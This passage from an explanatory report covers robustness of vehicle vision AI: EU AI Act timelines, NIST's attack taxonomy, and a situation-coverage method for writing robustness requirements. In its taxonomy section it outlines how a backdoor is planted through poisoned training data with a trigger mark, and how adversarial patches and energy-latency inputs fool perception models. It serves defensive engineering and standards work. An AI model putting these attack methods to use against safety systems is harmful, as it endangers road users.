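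An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or road traffic management. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that already come under EU safety legislation.

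Article 15 does not directly bind the sign recognition in an ordinary car from either date, because Article 2(2) of the Act exempts AI in type-approved vehicles from most of its requirements, including this one. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle regulations so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain further rules on AI safety components in vehicles. Article 15 can therefore affect carmakers' obligations only through those later rules. A roadside camera system that controls traffic lights, however, may have to comply with Article 15 directly from December 2027.

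### How NIST classifies attacks

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks, but in more detail than the standards or the AI Act. It classifies attacks on predictive models by their stage and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. The objective may be to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong answers or extract private information. A stop sign patch is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters a trained model's input to get a wrong answer.

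These categories help separate attacks that look alike on the road. A driver would see a sticker on the stop sign whether the attacker used a backdoor or an ordinary adversarial patch. In a backdoor attack, someone plants examples in the training data so that the model learns to react to a particular mark, such as a yellow square, and later puts that mark on a sign. The manufacturer can prevent this by controlling its training data, but that doesn't protect against an ordinary patch.

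Another category, the energy-latency attack, uses inputs that make a model consume more power or take longer to produce an output. In a car, a late output can be as dangerous as a wrong one. An overheated processor could cause the same delay by accident, but the taxonomy would not cover that failure.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. An engineer can use the taxonomy to check whether a test plan omits a type of attack, but needs another source for the pass criteria.

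### Separate teams or one list

The best argument for keeping accidents and attacks apart is that they need different evidence. Testers have to estimate how often accidents happen, but for attacks they have to search for the worst case. A single score that combined the two could hide a serious weakness. The work also needs different experts, because somebody who knows why a lens flares may know little about computing a patch.

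The argument against separating the two problems is that a change made to address one can affect the other. The system of Kees and colleagues lowers the confidence needed to report a pedestrian when the image is poor, which is sensible in fog. But an attacker who can degrade the image might exploit the lower threshold to make a false pedestrian appear. Neither a safety team that tests only natural fog nor a security team that tests only clear images would find this. Both teams could miss TPatch in the same way.

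Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a method that puts both kinds of cause on one list. It has three stages:

1. Experts list the factors that can degrade a camera's image, give each a few states and note which factors tend to occur together. A lens scratch, for example, may be absent, low or high.
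2. Engineers combine the states into a grid of situations and remove impossible combinations.
3. Each situation becomes part of a safety requirement. One example requires the system to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away, under the conditions in a given row of the grid.

The published table lists 22 factors in five groups: differences between individual cameras, ageing, use, environment, and interactions with the rest of the system. Sensor saturation is in the environment group. "Malicious attacks" is in the last group, along with distortion by the windscreen, power supply problems and electromagnetic interference.

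This method makes it harder to overlook attacks entirely, and ties each requirement to stated conditions instead of a vague demand for robustness. But the position paper includes no experiments, and its expert judgements are illustrative. The method also leaves out factors that only delay or drop images, so late images would need a separate requirement.

Its main practical problem is the number of situations to test. The five grids contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, 252 in total, so testing each situation on 3,000 signs would take 756,000 signs. But testing the grids separately never combines, say, a scratched lens with a low sun. Combining all five would give about 80.6 million situations, which would take about 242 billion signs at 3,000 each. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical situations to future work.

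Another problem is that the entry for attacks can only be "false" or "true". A "high" rating for scratches covers a limited range of images that engineers can sample, whereas "true" could mean any attack on the camera, from a crude laser to a computed disturbance. If a system missed none of 3,000 signs under one attack, that would be almost no evidence of how it would perform under another. A manufacturer could still keep attacks on the common list, so that both teams see them in combination with glare and scratches, but it should replace "true" with a threat model and test that entry by searching for the worst case.
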